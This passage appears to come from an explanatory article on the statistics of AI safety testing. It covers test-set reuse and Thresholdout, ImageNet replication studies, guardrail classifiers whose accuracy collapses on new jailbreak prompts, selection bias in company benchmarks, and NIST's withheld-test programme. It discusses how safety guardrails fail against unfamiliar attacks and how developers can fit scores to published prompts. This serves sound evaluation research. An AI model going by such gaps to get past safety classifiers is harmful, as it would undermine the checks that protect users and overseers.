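One of Dwork and colleagues' solutions is to limit how much the analyst learns. Suppose a safety test uses a hidden random sample of prompts, and the developer has learned only whether each of ten earlier versions passed. There are at most 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of results, and each would lead the developer to build a particular eleventh version. If an interval has probability β of missing the population rate for any version chosen in advance, that probability is at most 1,024β for the version actually built. Keeping it below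 5% requires a margin of about 4.1 standard errors instead of 1.96.

If the developer had instead seen ten harm rates to the nearest tenth of a point, there would be about 10^30 possible records, and the same argument would require nearly 12 standard errors. This is a worst-case bound, and few developers would exploit the results that fully, but it shows why a test can stay useful for longer if it reports less.

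Thresholdout, the reusable holdout method from Dwork and colleagues, gives more information when it is needed. A safety test using it would have an open set of development prompts and a hidden set, and would treat each new version as follows.

1. Calculate the version's harm rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, report only the rate on the development set.
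3. Otherwise, report the rate on the hidden set with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Most answers then show only that the two rates roughly agree. The number of versions tested can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them draw on the budget. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

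The formal guarantee is hard to use in practice. For 1,000 versions, a budget of ten, an error of at most 5 points, and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 69 million hidden prompts. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say the values in the proof aren't meant to be applied directly. The theorem also assumes that the hidden prompts are independent draws from a population, so it would not cover a hidden archive of successful jailbreaks.

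### What happened to image benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) later tested how much damage reuse does in computer vision, where researchers had been comparing models on the same public images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

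The models nevertheless kept almost the same ranking. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If later models had improved because they were tuned to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptation was unlikely to have caused the drop and suggested that the new images were slightly harder.

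Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a form of the winner's curse. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones by the share of annotators who agreed with each image's label, using about ten annotators per image. Some new images had matched only by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again with 40 annotators per image, it averaged 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the earlier measurements it had been slightly higher for the new images. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

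Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip. A red team could make the same mistake when it replaces an old prompt set with new prompts of "equal difficulty". If it matches the two sets on the results of one screening run and most candidate prompts are weak, the model will refuse the new prompts more often than the old ones and will seem to have improved.

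The stable rankings are some evidence that models can still be compared on an old benchmark. They are weaker evidence for safety tests, because developers can train directly on published jailbreaks, and some may do this far more than others.

### Safety sets in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence comes mainly from guardrails, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests or attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B performed best overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. For IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 points.

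Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts. The drop for Qwen3Guard is far too large to be chance, but the two sets also differ in content. Many of the new prompts present harmful requests as business or research tasks. More than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that let everything through would also score much better on the public set.

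*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector called protectai-v2, whose F1 score fell from 1.000 on a set that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. F1 runs from 0 for a detector that catches no attacks to 1 for a perfect one. *GuardNet* presents this drop as evidence of memorisation, but the second set contains a different kind of prompt, so the detector might have failed on it even if the first set had not overlapped with public data. Young's public prompts include the same JailbreakBench collection, which shows that whether a prompt set is new depends on the system being tested.

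A cleaner test would split one collection of prompts at random, publish half and hide the rest for several years. Recht and colleagues describe this design but knew of no such split for their image benchmarks. The two halves would differ only by chance, so a larger gap between their harm rates on later models would be good evidence that developers had adapted to the published half.

OpenAI's system cards show how selection enters a company's own comparisons. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that it would replace the set with harder "Production Benchmarks". In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it said it had built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It repeated both points in the April 2026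 card for GPT-5.5.

The warning is about the level of the error rates, but selection also affects comparisons between models. The older models' failures determined which cases went into the set, so a newer model that is no safer overall could score better simply because it fails on different cases. The size of this advantage depends on how correlated the models' failures are, and it can't be determined from their scores on the selected cases.

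### Withheld test sets

The US government has begun a testing programme, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that keeps its data secret. NIST (2026) published the programme's road map on July 24, 2026. Outside organisations contribute original datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. This is meant to prevent models from being trained on the test data. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty.

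AITE doesn't yet test for harmful responses. It launched with results from one model on three tests, which involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST's *FAQs* caution that models shouldn't be expected to perform similarly on new data and tasks, so the results describe fixed sets.

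Withholding prompts stops developers from training on them, but a developer who submits many versions can still learn from the scores. Withholding also can't correct for how the prompts were chosen. If a red team found them by attacking model A, the comparison favours model B even if they are secret. For adaptive red-teaming, testers could instead withhold the goals, run a new search against every model, and replace the goals once developers have seen them.
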